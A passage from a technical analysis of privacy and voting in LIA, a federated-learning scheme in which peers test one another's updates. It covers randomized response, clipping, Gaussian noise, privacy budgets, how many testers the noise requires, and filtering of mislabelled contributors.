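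If the tester stored one answer per contributor and reused it for every new update, the total would stop growing after the first round. But the votes would stop being useful for later rounds, because a contributor whose data became corrupted halfway through training would keep its old result.

The proof of differential privacy in LIA covers one vote, and neither way of storing answers gives a comparable guarantee for a tester's whole set of votes. Rokvic's claim in the abstract of the doctoral thesis, that differential privacy in LIA ensures that the influence approximation does not compromise client data, is therefore broader than the proof supports.

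Adding RAPPOR's second layer would only partly help. Suppose a tester's two stored answers are +1 and −1, and it uses the settings from the Windows test, sending +1 with probability 0.75 when the stored answer is +1 and 0.5 when it is −1. The coordinator would no longer see the groups exactly, but changing one true vote could still make a report up to twice as likely, since the probability of sending −1 is 0.25 when the stored answer is +1 and 0.5 when it is −1. For that one vote, ε is up to ln 2, or about 0.69, and the privacy losses would add up as the tester judged more contributors.

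### Keeping the total down

For values that change quickly and in a correlated way, Erlingsson and colleagues recommend setting a total privacy budget and using a small part of it for each report. Votes in LIA fit this description because they all depend on the same test data. If the total ε for a round of 99 votes is 1, simple addition allows about 0.01 per vote, and the tester can report truthfully only 50.3% of the time. The ρ method with δ = 0.00001 allows about 0.02 per vote, which raises the figure to 50.5%. Either way, the reports are almost random, and 99 of them are far too few to judge a contributor.

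The coordinator could instead ask each tester to judge fewer contributors. If it assigned ten contributors to each tester at random, a total ε of 1 would leave 0.1 for each vote, and testers would report truthfully 52.5% of the time. At the noise level LIA uses for a reported ε of 1, ten votes would have a total ε of 5 instead of 49.5. However, each contributor would receive about ten votes instead of 99. Rokvic and colleagues suggest testing each party only once, when it joins. This avoids repeated votes in later rounds but doesn't reduce the number of different parties a tester has to judge, so a founding member of a federation that grows to 100 could still cast 99 votes.

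If a tester uses separate records for each vote, its record-level ε stays at 0.5, because changing one record can affect only one vote. For 99 votes with 50 records each, the tester would need 4,950 labelled records. With only 50, it could divide them into five groups of ten and use each group for about 20 contributors. The record-level total would then be 20 × 0.5 = 10, but the smaller groups would make the true votes less reliable. A phone that produces new data every day could more easily use new records in each round. Using different records doesn't improve client-level privacy, because all the votes still come from the same party.

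A tester could also cast one vote per round on the combined update, as in the system by Andreina and colleagues. With randomized response at the same noise level, each round would then have an ε of 0.5, and ten rounds an ε of 5. But the coordinator could no longer tell which contributor caused a bad result. With secure summation, testers could still vote on each contributor and would each need to add less noise, but the 99 totals would still depend on the same test data, so their privacy losses would add up.

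The coordinator can also use post-processing to improve estimates from the noisy reports it already has. *Locally Differentially Private and Consistent Frequency Estimation of Longitudinal Data* (Marreiras Neto, Duarte Neto and colleagues) does this for estimates that collectors update over time, which use up more and more of the privacy budget. In peer testing, the coordinator could combine a contributor's totals from several rounds if the quality of that contributor's data changes slowly. This would not reduce the privacy loss from votes already cast, but it might allow testers to add more noise or vote less often.

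## What clipping and noise guarantee for an update, and what they cost

Randomized votes protect the tester's records. To protect its own training records, a LIA contributor clips its update to a maximum length, then adds Gaussian noise in proportion to that maximum. Both steps are standard in private machine learning. How much a tester can still learn from the noisy update depends mostly on whether the guarantee covers one training record or all of the contributor's data.

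### Clipping and the Gaussian mechanism

A gradient or an update is a list of numbers, and its length is the square root of the sum of their squares. Clipping shortens any vector g that is longer than a chosen limit C and leaves shorter ones alone:

clip(g) = g · min(1, C / ‖g‖).

Clipping never changes a vector's direction. With C = 1, it scales the vector (3, 4), which has length 5, down to (0.6, 0.8) and leaves (0.3, 0.4) as it is.

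Without a limit, no fixed amount of noise could hide a record, since a single odd record can produce a gradient of almost any length. After clipping, replacing one vector with another changes the output by at most 2C, which happens when both have length C and point in opposite directions. This largest possible change is the sensitivity, s. The Gaussian mechanism adds an independent draw of noise to every coordinate, and the standard formula for the noise's standard deviation is

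σ = s · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε.

For ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, this gives a standard deviation of 4.85s, or about 9.7C in every coordinate when s = 2C. Many papers compare datasets with and without a record, instead of datasets in which one record is replaced. That reduces the sensitivity to C and halves the noise, so the same ε means a weaker guarantee in those papers.

*Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (Balle and Wang, 2018) shows that the standard formula adds much more noise than necessary when ε is small and does not extend to large ε. Calculating the noise directly from the normal distribution reduced its variance by at least a third in the paper's experiments. At ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the exact calculation gives a standard deviation of about 7.5C instead of 9.7C. The calculations below use the standard formula, and the exact one would change them only slightly.

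*AdaDPIGU* (2025), which proposes an adaptive method, notes that a good fixed value for the clipping limit C is hard to set in advance. A low limit shortens long gradients to the length of ordinary ones, which distorts their average, while a high limit adds noise to cover lengths that rarely occur. If a vector is already at the limit, lowering C doesn't make it larger relative to the noise, because both shrink in proportion.

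### One record's gradient or the whole update

DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), which Martín Abadi and colleagues introduced in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016), clips inside the training loop. In each step, whoever is training the model does the following:

1. Compute a separate gradient for each example in the batch.
2. Clip each of these gradients to length C.
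3. Add them up and add Gaussian noise to the sum.
4. Divide by the batch size and move the parameters accordingly.

The protected unit is a single training example. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practical guide, stresses that each example's gradient must be clipped before the gradients are averaged, and says that computing these separate gradients is the slowest part of the method. This would be easy for a LIA contributor, which has only 100 examples and one small layer to train.

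The method in *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (McMahan, Ramage and colleagues, 2017) protects all of a user's data. Each user trains without noise and clips the finished update. *Achieving Flexible Local Differential Privacy in Federated Learning via Influence Functions* (Carey and Wu, 2025) describes this method as adding noise to the averaged update. This is the central model of differential privacy, so users have to trust the server, which sees every clipped update before the noise is added.

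A trusted server can add less noise because it adds it to the average of many updates. If n users take part in a round, replacing one user's data changes the average by at most 2C/n, so at ε = 1 the average needs noise of 9.7C/n. With 5,000 phones, that is about 0.002C per coordinate. This is why McMahan and colleagues could report a negligible loss of accuracy, on the condition that there are enough users. A LIA tester judges one contributor's update by itself, so n is 1. The contributor must also add all the noise, because it trusts neither the testers nor the coordinator.

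Rokvic and colleagues don't make clear whether the guarantee covers a whole party or a single record. Their 2022 text claims "strong local differential privacy guarantees" and follows McMahan and colleagues, which would suggest a whole party. But it also mentions bounding the gradient, and the 2024 version refers to DP-SGD, which protects single records. The 2022 description of the step gives no value for the clipping limit, the noise or δ. The same text applies its reported ε to both the training data and the votes, but the formula for that ε contains only p, the probability of replacing a vote with a coin flip, so it can't be used to calculate the contributor's guarantee.

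### How much of the update survives

The choice of unit determines whether a tester can learn anything from the update. To first order, the change in a tester's loss from a small update depends only on how far the update moves the model along the tester's own gradient. In the best case, an honest update points in the direction that lowers the tester's loss fastest.

If the guarantee covers the whole update, then in that direction the signal is at most C and the noise has a standard deviation of 9.7C. The probability that the noisy update moves the loss the right way is then at most Φ(1/9.7), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is about 54%, compared with 50% for a coin flip.

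If the guarantee covers one record among 100, each record's gradient is clipped to a length of at most C, and the sum can reach 100C. Replacing one record still changes the sum by at most 2C, so the noise stays at 9.7C. Real gradients point in different directions, so their sum is shorter, but even a sum of 10C gives the right sign 85% of the time after noise is added.

| Single release, ε = 1, δ = 0.00001 | Whole update protected | One record of 100 protected |
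|---|---|---|
| What the contributor clips | The finished update | Each record's gradient |
| Largest possible signal | C | 100C |
| Noise per coordinate | 9.7C | 9.7C |
| Right sign, largest signal | 54% | Almost 100% |
| Right sign, a tenth of that signal | 50.4% | 85% |

These figures come from a calculation that treats the loss as linear, not from an experiment. For whole-update protection, though, 54% is also the upper limit on how often anyone can correctly tell which of two clipped updates produced a noisy vector. No pair is easier to tell apart than a vector of length C and its opposite. The best rule for that pair is to choose whichever is closer to the noisy vector, and it is right 54% of the time.

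The ceiling helps determine what LIA protects. Rokvic and colleagues report that at ε = 1, with 100 parties, the filter caught more than 90% of the bad contributors and rejected few good ones when the data were IID. Those results would be practically impossible if LIA protected whole updates with that ε and δ. Their simulations must have added much less noise to the updates than whole-update protection requires, and record-level protection seems the most likely explanation.

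Record-level protection leaves the contributor's dataset as a whole exposed. *Federated Learning Architecture* (2026) gives the rule that ε for a group is the record-level ε multiplied by the number of records. That would turn ε = 1 into ε = 100 here, but the rule works in this simple form only when δ = 0. With Gaussian noise, δ also grows, and keeping it at 0.00001 for all 100 records raises ε to about 300, which is practically no protection.

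### Why more testers do not help

When testers randomize their votes, each does so independently, so the errors tend to cancel in a large tally. The noise on an update doesn't cancel this way because every tester receives the same noisy update. If the noise outweighs the signal, the update becomes harmful, and 99 testers who judge it correctly will all vote against it. Adding testers makes the verdict on the noisy update more accurate, but that verdict can still be wrong about the contributor's data.

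Testers with different data have different gradients, so the noise affects some more than others. The 54% ceiling still applies to all of them together, because everything they know about the contributor comes from the same noisy vector.

If a contributor sent each of the 99 testers a separate copy with fresh noise, the testers could average their copies and reduce the noise by a factor of √99, or about 10. To keep the total guarantee at ε = 1, the contributor would have to add about 10 times as much noise to each copy, or 96C per coordinate. Each true vote would then be right 50.4% of the time in the best case, and a majority of 99 such votes would be right about 53% of the time, slightly less often than with a single shared copy.

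The problem is milder with record-level protection but doesn't go away. If honest contributors have a signal of 10C and testers have similar data, the noise reverses the verdict on 15% of the contributors. Among 70 honest contributors, about 10 are wrongly rejected, regardless of how many testers vote.

The noise averages out when the coordinator combines the accepted updates, because each contributor draws its own. Across 100 contributors, the standard deviation falls from 9.7C to 0.97C per coordinate. A trusted server that added the noise itself would need only 0.097C.

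### Fewer coordinates, less damage

Rokvic and colleagues send only the last layer, partly to reduce the damage from noise. The noise affects every coordinate, so the length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of coordinates. With ten classes, noise of 9.7C in each of the last layer's roughly 7,700 parameters gives a vector about 850C long. Across all 86 million parameters of the Vision Transformer, the length would be about 90,000C.

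This does not change the 54%, since a first-order estimate depends only on the noise in one direction. It matters because real losses are curved. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, is a convex function of the last layer's parameters, so random noise in them raises the loss on average. The expected increase is roughly proportional to the square of the noise's length. If the average curvature were the same in both cases, noise in the last layer would raise the loss about 11,000 times less than noise in the whole model.

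The remaining damage pushes votes towards −1 for both good and bad contributors, so a simple majority rule would reject too many of them. LIA's k-means threshold can adjust to a shift that affects everyone equally, but it cannot recover a difference between contributors that the noise has hidden.

Testers can also shrink the noisy update before they try it. Multiplying it by 0.01 makes the first-order effect 100 times smaller and the damage from curvature 10,000 times smaller. This is post-processing, so it doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee, but it can't correct a wrong sign. Balle and Wang found that a related denoising step, which uses the known distribution of the noise, dramatically improved accuracy when the output had many coordinates.

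*Differentially Private Image Classification from Features* suggests a similar advantage in training. Its abstract cites recent work in which privately training only the last layer of a pre-trained model gave the best results. This works only if the other layers already extract good features, so the model the coordinator broadcasts must include such layers.

### Several epochs and several rounds

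LIA's contributors trained for up to nine epochs. Under DP-SGD, each pass over the data uses every record again, which adds to the privacy loss. The ρ method from the previous section also works here. A Gaussian release has ρ = s²/(2σ²), which is 0.021 at a noise level of 9.7C. Suppose a contributor uses all 100 records in one step per epoch. After nine epochs, ρ is 0.19 and the total ε is about 3.2, whereas simply adding the ε of each epoch would give 9. To keep the total at 1, the contributor has to add three times as much noise in each step, or 29C per coordinate.

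The signal also grows with the number of epochs. If all nine gradients had the same direction and length, the accumulated signal would be nine times as long as one gradient. The accumulated noise would have a standard deviation of √9 × 29C = 87C, also nine times the original 9.7C, so the signal-to-noise ratio would stay the same. In practice, gradients tend to get shorter as the loss falls, so later epochs add less signal for the same noise.

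Larger training runs limit their total privacy loss by using only a sample of the records at each step. *Lap2* (2026), a paper on privacy noise for high-dimensional models, explains that the privacy loss from a DP-SGD step scales with the square of the share of records in the batch. Using a tenth of the records therefore reduces the loss per step to about a hundredth. A contributor with 100 records can't gain much from this, because a batch of ten also has only a tenth of the signal.

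When a party clips the finished update instead, the number of epochs doesn't affect the guarantee, because the party releases a single vector of length at most C however it trained. But each round adds another release, which raises the total ε. Ten rounds at ε = 1 each give a total of about 3.3, and 100 rounds give about 12.

### Measured losses of accuracy

The drawbacks of clipping and noise vary widely across published experiments. McMahan and colleagues trained language models on data from a large number of users and found that the private models were similar in quality to models trained without noise, but required more computation. A table in *Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation* (Wei, Nait-Abdesselam and Jammine, 2026) lists the settings of the McMahan experiments as up to 763,430 users, an ε between 2.0 and 4.6, and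 δ = 10⁻⁹.

Nayak (2024), in *Differentially Private Federated Learning with Byzantine-Robust Aggregation*, tested a case closer to peer testing, where each party adds noise to its own update. The task was artificial fraud detection on 12,000 records, about 30% of them in the smaller class. Twenty clients held non-IID data, and five of them attacked the model by reversing and doubling their updates. Nayak compared plain averaging with a trimmed mean, which drops the most extreme values in each coordinate before averaging.

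| After 60 rounds | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy with clipping and noise |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging, under attack | 67.7% | 66.3% |
| Trimmed mean, under attack | 76.7% | 65.1% |
| Plain averaging, no attackers | 84.1% | Not reported |

Adding noise lowered the score by 1.4 points with plain averaging and 11.6 points with the trimmed mean. The 1.4-point drop is not reassuring, because the attack had already ruined that model. For comparison, always guessing the larger class would score about 70%. The drop with the trimmed mean is more relevant to voting, because both methods have to tell good updates from bad ones after the noise has spread them out. There was no noisy run without attackers, so the effect of noise alone is unknown.

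Nayak aims for client-level privacy and uses a rough formula to estimate ε, which gives about 9 for the main run. The formula assumes that each client takes part in one round out of 20, but in the algorithm every client takes part in every round. The noise was only 0.2C per coordinate, about a fiftieth of what ε = 1 requires for one release. Against a server that sees every client's update, the ρ method gives an ε of about 3,400 after 60 rounds, which offers no practical protection. The privacy mechanism still lowered the model's accuracy by 11.6 points.

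In a doctoral thesis from EPFL, *Privacy and Robustness in Federated Learning*, Stephan (2025) also combined differential privacy with defences against bad updates. The theory suggests that the loss of accuracy may become prohibitive as the number of parameters grows. In the experiments, even relatively small models could lose noticeable accuracy unless the parties used larger batches. The benefit of larger batches is consistent with the record-level calculation above, where 1,000 records can produce a signal of up to 1,000C against the same noise. *Differentially Private Clustered Federated Learning* describes a similar difficulty for methods that group clients by the kind of data they have. These methods are already prone to errors, and privacy noise makes the errors worse.

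Parties can avoid much of the accuracy loss if nobody needs to see their separate updates. Wei and colleagues have clients add Laplace noise and then split their updates among several servers, and report substantially higher accuracy than with local noise alone. Stephan used homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute on encrypted data, and matched the accuracy of training without privacy on standard tasks. However, the server-side computation is slow, and the encryption protects against a curious server but does not limit what the finished model reveals. Neither approach suits LIA in its current form, because its testers need to see each update.

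### Clipping as a defence

Apart from its role in privacy, clipping limits an attacker's influence on the model. An attacker who multiplies a harmful update by 100 gains nothing if the coordinator shortens it to C. In an average of 100 clipped updates, no single party can move the model by more than C/100. Stephan argues that researchers have underestimated this benefit and that a fixed clipping limit restricts it. Stephan's thesis introduces ARC, an adaptive clipping scheme, and proves that it preserves the guarantees of the robust averaging methods it is used with. In Stephan's experiments, ARC helped most when there were attackers and the parties' data differed.

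Clipping limits only the size of an update, so it doesn't alter a backdoor update of ordinary length. In LIA, each contributor also clips its own update. An honest-but-curious contributor will do this properly, but an attacker doesn't have to. The testers can't reliably detect an unclipped update by its length, because the noise makes honest updates long too. With noise of 9.7C per coordinate, an honest last layer differs from the broadcast one by about 850C. An attacker could send a noiseless change of the same length, pointing entirely in a harmful direction, and the testers would have to detect it through the votes.

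### Randomizing the training data instead

A party can also add noise to its records before training. Training on the noisy records is then post-processing, so the party can run as many epochs and send as many updates as it likes without further privacy loss. Randomized response suits categorical records. Carey and Wu randomize each protected attribute separately, using the general rule for d possible answers. Each attribute has its own ε, and a record's ε is the sum of these.

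*Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (Ozturk, Karatas Baydogmus and colleagues, 2025) measured how randomization affects accuracy, using about 26,000 health records divided among three simulated clients. Each client randomized its data and derived a set of if-then rules for predicting hypertension, and the server merged the rules. Accuracy was 97% without randomization and 83% at ε = 1.

The effect was uneven. The model still identified 97% of the people with hypertension, down from 99%, but it wrongly flagged 35% of those without it, up from 5%. A model like this could do harm in a clinic, even though its average of 83% sounds tolerable.

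The strength of the guarantee is uncertain because Ozturk and colleagues don't state whether ε = 1 applies to each attribute or to a whole record. Their data had 12 columns after preparation, including the diagnosis. If they randomized every column with ε = 1, the record-level ε is 12. If they divided a total ε of 1 equally among the columns, a yes-or-no attribute would keep its true value only 52% of the time. An accuracy of 83% would then be very surprising, so the weaker, per-attribute guarantee is more likely.

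A client may later want stronger protection than it first chose. Carey and Wu use influence functions to estimate how the model would change if one client randomized its data again with a smaller ε. In tests with five clients, the estimated model's accuracy was mostly within five percentage points of a fully retrained model's. On census income data, the estimate took 8 seconds, compared with about 24 minutes for retraining. On a medical dataset of around 400 records, the accuracy gap grew to 17.5 points when three clients changed their ε at once. Earlier updates keep their original, weaker guarantee, so an observer who kept them still has whatever information they revealed.

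Randomizing training data would also interfere with peer testing. If an honest LIA contributor protects its data by randomizing only the labels of its images, with ten classes and ε = 1, each label stays correct with probability e/(9 + e), or 23%, so 77% are wrong. In the LIA simulations, bad contributors had random labels on 90% of their images, which leaves about 81% of the labels wrong. Testers would have great difficulty telling an honest contributor like this from a bad one, and the filter would probably reject both.

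## Calculating how many voters the noise requires

Adding testers makes the outcome of a noisy vote more reliable, though it cannot repair a noisy update. The number of testers a federation needs depends on ε and, even more, on how strongly the testers agree.

### The mean and spread of the tally

Suppose N testers vote on one contributor, and let V be the total of their true votes. If 59 testers vote +1 and 40 vote −1, V is 19. A tester with true vote v reports v with probability 1 − p/2 and −v with probability p/2, so its report has the mean

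(1 − p/2)·v − (p/2)·v = (1 − p)·v.

The report is always +1 or −1, so its square is 1 and its variance is 1 − (1 − p)². The testers draw their noise independently, so both the means and the variances add up:

mean of the noisy total = (1 − p)·V

variance of the noisy total = N·(1 − (1 − p)²).

The noise multiplies the expected total by 1 − p, so the noisy total is biased, contrary to Rokvic and colleagues' statement that it "will match the true value in expectation". At a reported ε of 1, p is 0.755, and 99 testers who all favour an update produce an expected total of 24.2. The coordinator has to divide the noisy total by 1 − p to get an unbiased estimate of the true total, 99. *Distributed Private Data Analysis* (Beimel, Nissim and Omri, 2011) includes a similar correction in its protocol for counting yes-or-no answers.

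The mistake does little harm to LIA's filter. If every tester uses the same p, all the totals shrink by the same factor, so a majority rule and the k-means threshold both produce the same results as they would after rescaling. Rokvic and colleagues also suggest that the coordinator could pay contributors according to their totals. The mistake matters more there, because unanimous support would look weak.

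LIA also allows testers to choose their own p, which can give them unequal influence. A vote with a reported ε of 2 adds 0.46 to the expected total, while one with a reported ε of 0.5 adds only 0.12, so the tester that wants more privacy has about a quarter of the influence. The coordinator can restore equal influence by dividing each report by that tester's own 1 − p, but then a single report at ε = 0.5 counts as +8 or −8 and adds a lot of noise.

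Larger federations do better because the mean grows in proportion to N while the standard deviation grows only with √N. The following figures use the normal approximation:

| Testers | Reported ε | True votes | Mean of noisy total | Standard deviation | Chance of a reversed majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1 | 99 to 0 | 24.2 | 9.6 | 0.6% |
| 99 | 1 | 59 to 40 | 4.7 | 9.6 | 31% |
| 499 | 0.75 | 499 to 0 | 92.5 | 22 | 0.001% |

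Even a 0.6% error rate per contributor adds up when a coordinator judges many of them. With 70 good contributors and unanimous testers, the chance that at least one contributor ends up below zero is about 34%.

### A formula for the number of testers

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for sums of independent quantities with a limited range, turns this into a general rule. For N reports between −1 and +1, the probability that the total falls at least t below its mean is at most exp(−t²/(2N)). Let m be the true margin as a share of the voters, so m = 1 for a unanimous vote and m = 0.2 for a split of 60 to 40. The noise can reverse the majority only if it moves the total by at least t = (1 − p)·m·N. The probability of this is at most

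exp(−N·m²·(1 − p)²/2).

To keep it below a tolerated error β, it is enough to have

N ≥ 2 ln(1/β) / (m²·(1 − p)²).

With β = 1%, the formula gives these numbers of testers:

| Reported ε | All agree | 75 to 25 | 60 to 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 596 | 2,383 | 14,891 |
| 1 | 154 | 615 | 3,839 |
| 2 | 44 | 173 | 1,079 |

These numbers are sufficient but not necessary. The normal approximation suggests that 85 unanimous testers would be enough at a reported ε of 1, instead of 154. N depends on β only through its logarithm, so cutting the tolerated error from 1% to 0.01% only doubles the number from 154 to 308. This stricter β keeps the chance of any mistake among 100 contributors below 1%.

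Disagreement among testers raises the number required much more than stronger privacy does. Halving the reported ε from 1 to 0.5 roughly quadruples the number of testers needed, but going from unanimity to a 60-to-40 split multiplies it by 25. Without privacy noise, the coordinator would count a 60-to-40 vote correctly every time. Disagreement matters because it leaves a smaller margin, which the noise can more easily overturn. At a reported ε of 1, a federation with 99 testers can keep the chance of a reversal to 5% only if at least 82 of them agree. That much agreement is hard to reach when the parties' data are non-IID and honest testers have good reasons to disagree.

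Testers whose data are irrelevant to an update cause the same problem. *The Role of Interactivity in Local Differential Privacy* (2019) describes a protocol that takes the majority of a group's randomized answers. On average, only one user in 2d has relevant data, and the others answer with coin flips. In LIA's notation, the proof uses a group size proportional to d²·log d/(1 − p)², so making relevant users ten times rarer requires more than a hundred times as many users.

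LIA's k-means threshold can reduce the effect of disagreement among testers because it compares contributors with one another. Suppose 99 testers split 59 to 40 in favor of each good contributor but vote unanimously against each bad one. At a reported ε of 1, the expected total is 4.7 for a good contributor and −24.2 for a bad one, and the threshold lies near −9.8. A good contributor then falls below the threshold about 7% of the time, compared with 31% under a majority rule, but a bad contributor gets through about 7% of the time, compared with 0.6%. With this threshold, m in the formula becomes half the gap between the two groups' margins, or about 0.6 here.

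### When testers have a fixed budget

The formula uses the ε of a single vote, but each of LIA's testers casts more votes as the federation grows. Suppose each tester allows a total ε of 1 for N votes, with δ = 0.00001. The ρ method then permits a per-vote ε of about 0.2/√N, which makes 1 − p about 0.1/√N. A unanimous vote then has an expected total of 0.1·√N and a standard deviation of about √N. The ratio between them is 0.1 for any number of testers N, so the noisy majority is right only 54% of the time. If the ε values are simply added instead, the majority becomes less accurate as N grows.

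Rokvic and colleagues' recommendation to add participants therefore works only if the testers accept a growing total ε or don't have to judge every newcomer. If each tester votes only once, with a true ε of 1 (a reported ε of 2), 44 unanimous testers per contributor are enough for an error of 1%. A federation of 500 established parties could judge 11 newcomers this way if the testers were unanimous, but none if they split 60 to 40.

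### Adding the noise once

In the central model, changing one vote moves the total by at most 2, so Laplace noise for ε = 0.5 has a standard deviation of about 5.7 votes for any number of testers. In the local model, randomized response with the same per-vote ε has a standard deviation, after rescaling, of about 39 votes for 99 testers and 88 for 499. In the 59-to-40 case, central noise would reverse the majority 0.4% of the time, compared with 31% for local noise.

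Pooling also makes extra participants useful when each tester has a fixed privacy budget. If 99 testers each vote on 99 contributors, one tester can change every total by 2, so the list of totals has a sensitivity of 2√99, or about 20. Gaussian noise that gives each tester a total ε of 1 then has a standard deviation of about 96 votes, and a unanimous total keeps the right sign 85% of the time. With 499 testers and contributors, the standard deviation rises to about 216 votes, but a unanimous total keeps the right sign 99% of the time.

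A better way of randomizing votes cannot close this gap. Beimel and colleagues prove that when each party sends a single locally private message, the error in a count of n answers is at least of order √n/ε. Their proof covers the easier task of deciding whether a count is zero or at least some larger value, and they extend it to other thresholds. Comparing a count with a threshold is close to what a LIA coordinator does.

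Their bound weakens when the parties can exchange messages over many rounds. *Triangle Counting with Local Edge Differential Privacy* (2023) cites a later result that closes this gap by showing that even an interactive protocol has an error of at least order √n/ε when ε is below 1 and δ is small enough. *Local, Private, Efficient Protocols for Succinct Histograms* (2015) finds that allowing a small δ does not change the order of the error.

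*Heavy Hitters and the Structure of Local Privacy* (2017) also accounts for the failure probability β, and proves a lower bound on error of order √(n·log(1/β))/ε for non-interactive protocols. Hoeffding's inequality gives an error of the same order for randomized response. A better local protocol might therefore reduce the number of testers by a constant factor, but the number would still grow with 1/m² and, for small ε, with 1/ε².

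Beimel and colleagues also give a protocol for the distributed model, in which the parties encrypt their slightly noisy answers and must all cooperate to decrypt the sum. Even if half the parties collude and subtract their own noise, half of the noise variance remains. The error is of order log n/ε, which is far below √n/ε for large n.

The advantage of pooling is less clear at LIA's scale, and it may not help a small federation. With natural logarithms, the noise formula in that protocol gives a standard deviation of about 45 votes for 99 testers at ε = 0.5, slightly worse than the 39 for randomized response. For 499 testers it gives 61, compared with 88 for randomized response. The formula is cautious, so a tighter calculation could reduce the noise.

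### Shuffling the votes

Shuffling is a compromise between local and pooled noise. Each tester randomizes its vote and sends it to an intermediary, which collects all the votes on a contributor, removes the testers' names and forwards the votes in random order. The coordinator can then learn only how many of the randomized votes were +1 and how many were −1, so the other testers' noise helps hide each vote.

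With a per-vote ε of 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, shuffling lowers the ε for one contributor's tally to below 0.2 with 99 testers and below 0.1 with 499, without changing the tally's accuracy. Testers could instead keep the original guarantee and add less noise, because the privacy of a shuffled tally depends mainly on the total number of coin flips. As the federation grows, each tester can flip a coin less often.

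*Private Counting from Anonymous Messages* (2021) proves that with shuffling, if each party sends only one message, the expected squared error must be at least of order log n, however long the messages are. Single-message shuffling therefore can't quite match the constant error of noise added once, but this limit is far below the order-n squared error of local noise.

The testers have to trust the intermediary not to reveal who sent which vote. If it reveals this, each tester is still protected by its own coin flips, but less so if the testers have reduced their noise. Even with the intermediary, a tester's privacy losses from separate tallies add up.

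### Experiments with synthetic ballots

In *Local Differential Privacy in Voting* (2023), David, Giustolisi and colleagues tested whether local noise would change the results of simulated elections. They compared randomized response, Laplace noise, Gaussian noise, basic RAPPOR and local hashing, which compresses each answer with a random function before randomizing it. They ran each setting 1,000 times and counted how often the noisy result matched the true one.

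Randomized response did best in yes-or-no votes, followed by Laplace noise, RAPPOR and local hashing, with Gaussian noise last. Differences in variance help explain this order. For 99 voters and ε = 0.5, adding Laplace noise to each vote separately gives the total a standard deviation of 56 votes, compared with 39 for randomized response. Gaussian noise with δ = 0.00001, the value David and colleagues used for 100,000 voters, has a standard deviation more than three times that of Laplace noise.

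With 100,000 voters, every mechanism except Gaussian noise preserved the result at ε = 0.5 when the "yes" share was outside the range from 48% to 52%. David and colleagues report the same for a million voters at ε = 0.1. The second claim seems slightly too strong at the edge of the range, because the tally formulas predict that randomized response would reverse a vote with 48% support about 2% of the time. They show results for 20, 40, 45 and 50% support, and at 45% the predicted error is practically zero.

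The size of the smallest electorate is uncertain. The experiment's description gives 1,000 voters, but the discussion refers to 10,000. At ε = 1 and 45% support, randomized response should reverse the outcome of roughly 5% of votes with 1,000 voters and almost none with 10,000, so the reported lack of errors fits 10,000 better.

No mechanism was reliable when support was close to 50%. David and colleagues therefore had the system withhold the result if the estimated share was too close to half. With a million voters and ε = 0.5, withholding results between 49% and 51% prevented all wrong results in their runs, but a range from 49.5% to 50.5% was too narrow. With 100,000 voters, they needed ε = 1 and a range at least as wide as 49% to 51%.

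A LIA coordinator could also leave close cases undecided, but it has far fewer voters. With 99 testers and a reported ε of 1, a zone of two standard deviations around zero runs from about −19 to +19. Roughly 30% of contributors with unanimous support would fall inside it. Asking the testers to vote again would use more of their privacy budgets, which David and colleagues avoid by assuming a single election.

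They also simulated elections with ten options, where RAPPOR generally did best. In one dataset, each option had half as many votes as the one before. With a million voters and ε = 1, most mechanisms ranked the first six options correctly but began to fail when neighbouring options differed by about 0.4 percentage points. A coordinator ranking contributors, rather than just filtering out bad ones, would face a similar problem with close totals.

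Some federations may want to give more weight to the votes of testers with more data. *DPWeVote* (Yan, Liu and Liu, 2018) presents a scheme for business partners whose votes have weights of 1, 2 or 3. Each partner randomizes its weight and its opinion separately, using half of ε for each. The server estimates the total weight in favour and checks whether it exceeds half of the estimated total weight.

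Yan and colleagues ran the scheme 2,000 times per setting on random weights and opinions. They compared it with a baseline that adds Laplace noise to each weight and opinion:

| Voters | Accuracy at ε = 0.1 | Accuracy at ε = 1 | Laplace baseline at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50.7% | 56.8% | 52.7% |
| 50 | 50.8% | 56.3% | 52.1% |
| 100 | 50.8% | 56.3% | 52.0% |

At 56%, the result is only slightly better than a coin flip, though Yan and colleagues call the utility acceptable. They were surprised that more voters did not clearly improve accuracy, even though the squared error of the estimated threshold at ε = 1 fell from 0.135 with 10 voters to 0.013 with 100. They suspected that errors in the two randomized steps were offsetting each other.

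The random opinions offer a simpler explanation. When each voter is equally likely to give either answer, the typical margin is about √N votes. The noise also grows with √N, so adding voters doesn't improve the ratio of margin to noise. For unweighted votes, the noisy majority is right with probability 1/2 + arcsin(1 − p)/π. With half of ε allocated to the opinion, this gives 50.8% at ε = 0.1 and 57.9% at ε = 1, close to the measured results. The experiment therefore shows how the scheme performs on evenly divided questions, the hardest case, but provides little evidence about updates that most testers recognize as good or bad.

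Weighting the votes makes the noise slightly worse even when the weights are public. If 99 testers are split equally among the three weights and all of them agree, the weighted tally is about as reliable as a tally of 85 equal votes. Hiding the weights has a larger effect. At a total ε of 1, using half of it to hide the weight reduces the share of truthful opinions from 73% to 62%, so a federation that can publish its testers' weights should do so.

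## Simulations of filtering bad data with noisy votes

The election experiments used made-up ballots, whereas Rokvic and colleagues simulated LIA with real model updates, so their results also depend on how well a briefly trained update reveals bad data. In their 2022 results, with 100 participants and a reported ε of 1, the filter caught more than 90% of the bad participants in every setting. It also rejected many honest participants when the data were non-IID across participants.

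### One round with 100 participants

Each simulation ran a Vision Transformer through a single round on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, with 100 training images and 50 test images per participant.

Rokvic and colleagues made 30 of the 100 participants bad contributors by giving random labels to 90% of their training images. This left about 81% of those participants' labels wrong on CIFAR-10 and 89% on CIFAR-100.

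Only the training batches seem to have had random labels, so the bad contributors would still have voted using correctly labelled test images. In practice, a party that mislabels its training data would probably mislabel its test data too. If the 30 bad contributors voted at random and everyone else favoured an honest update, the chance of a reversed majority would rise from 0.6% to about 4%.

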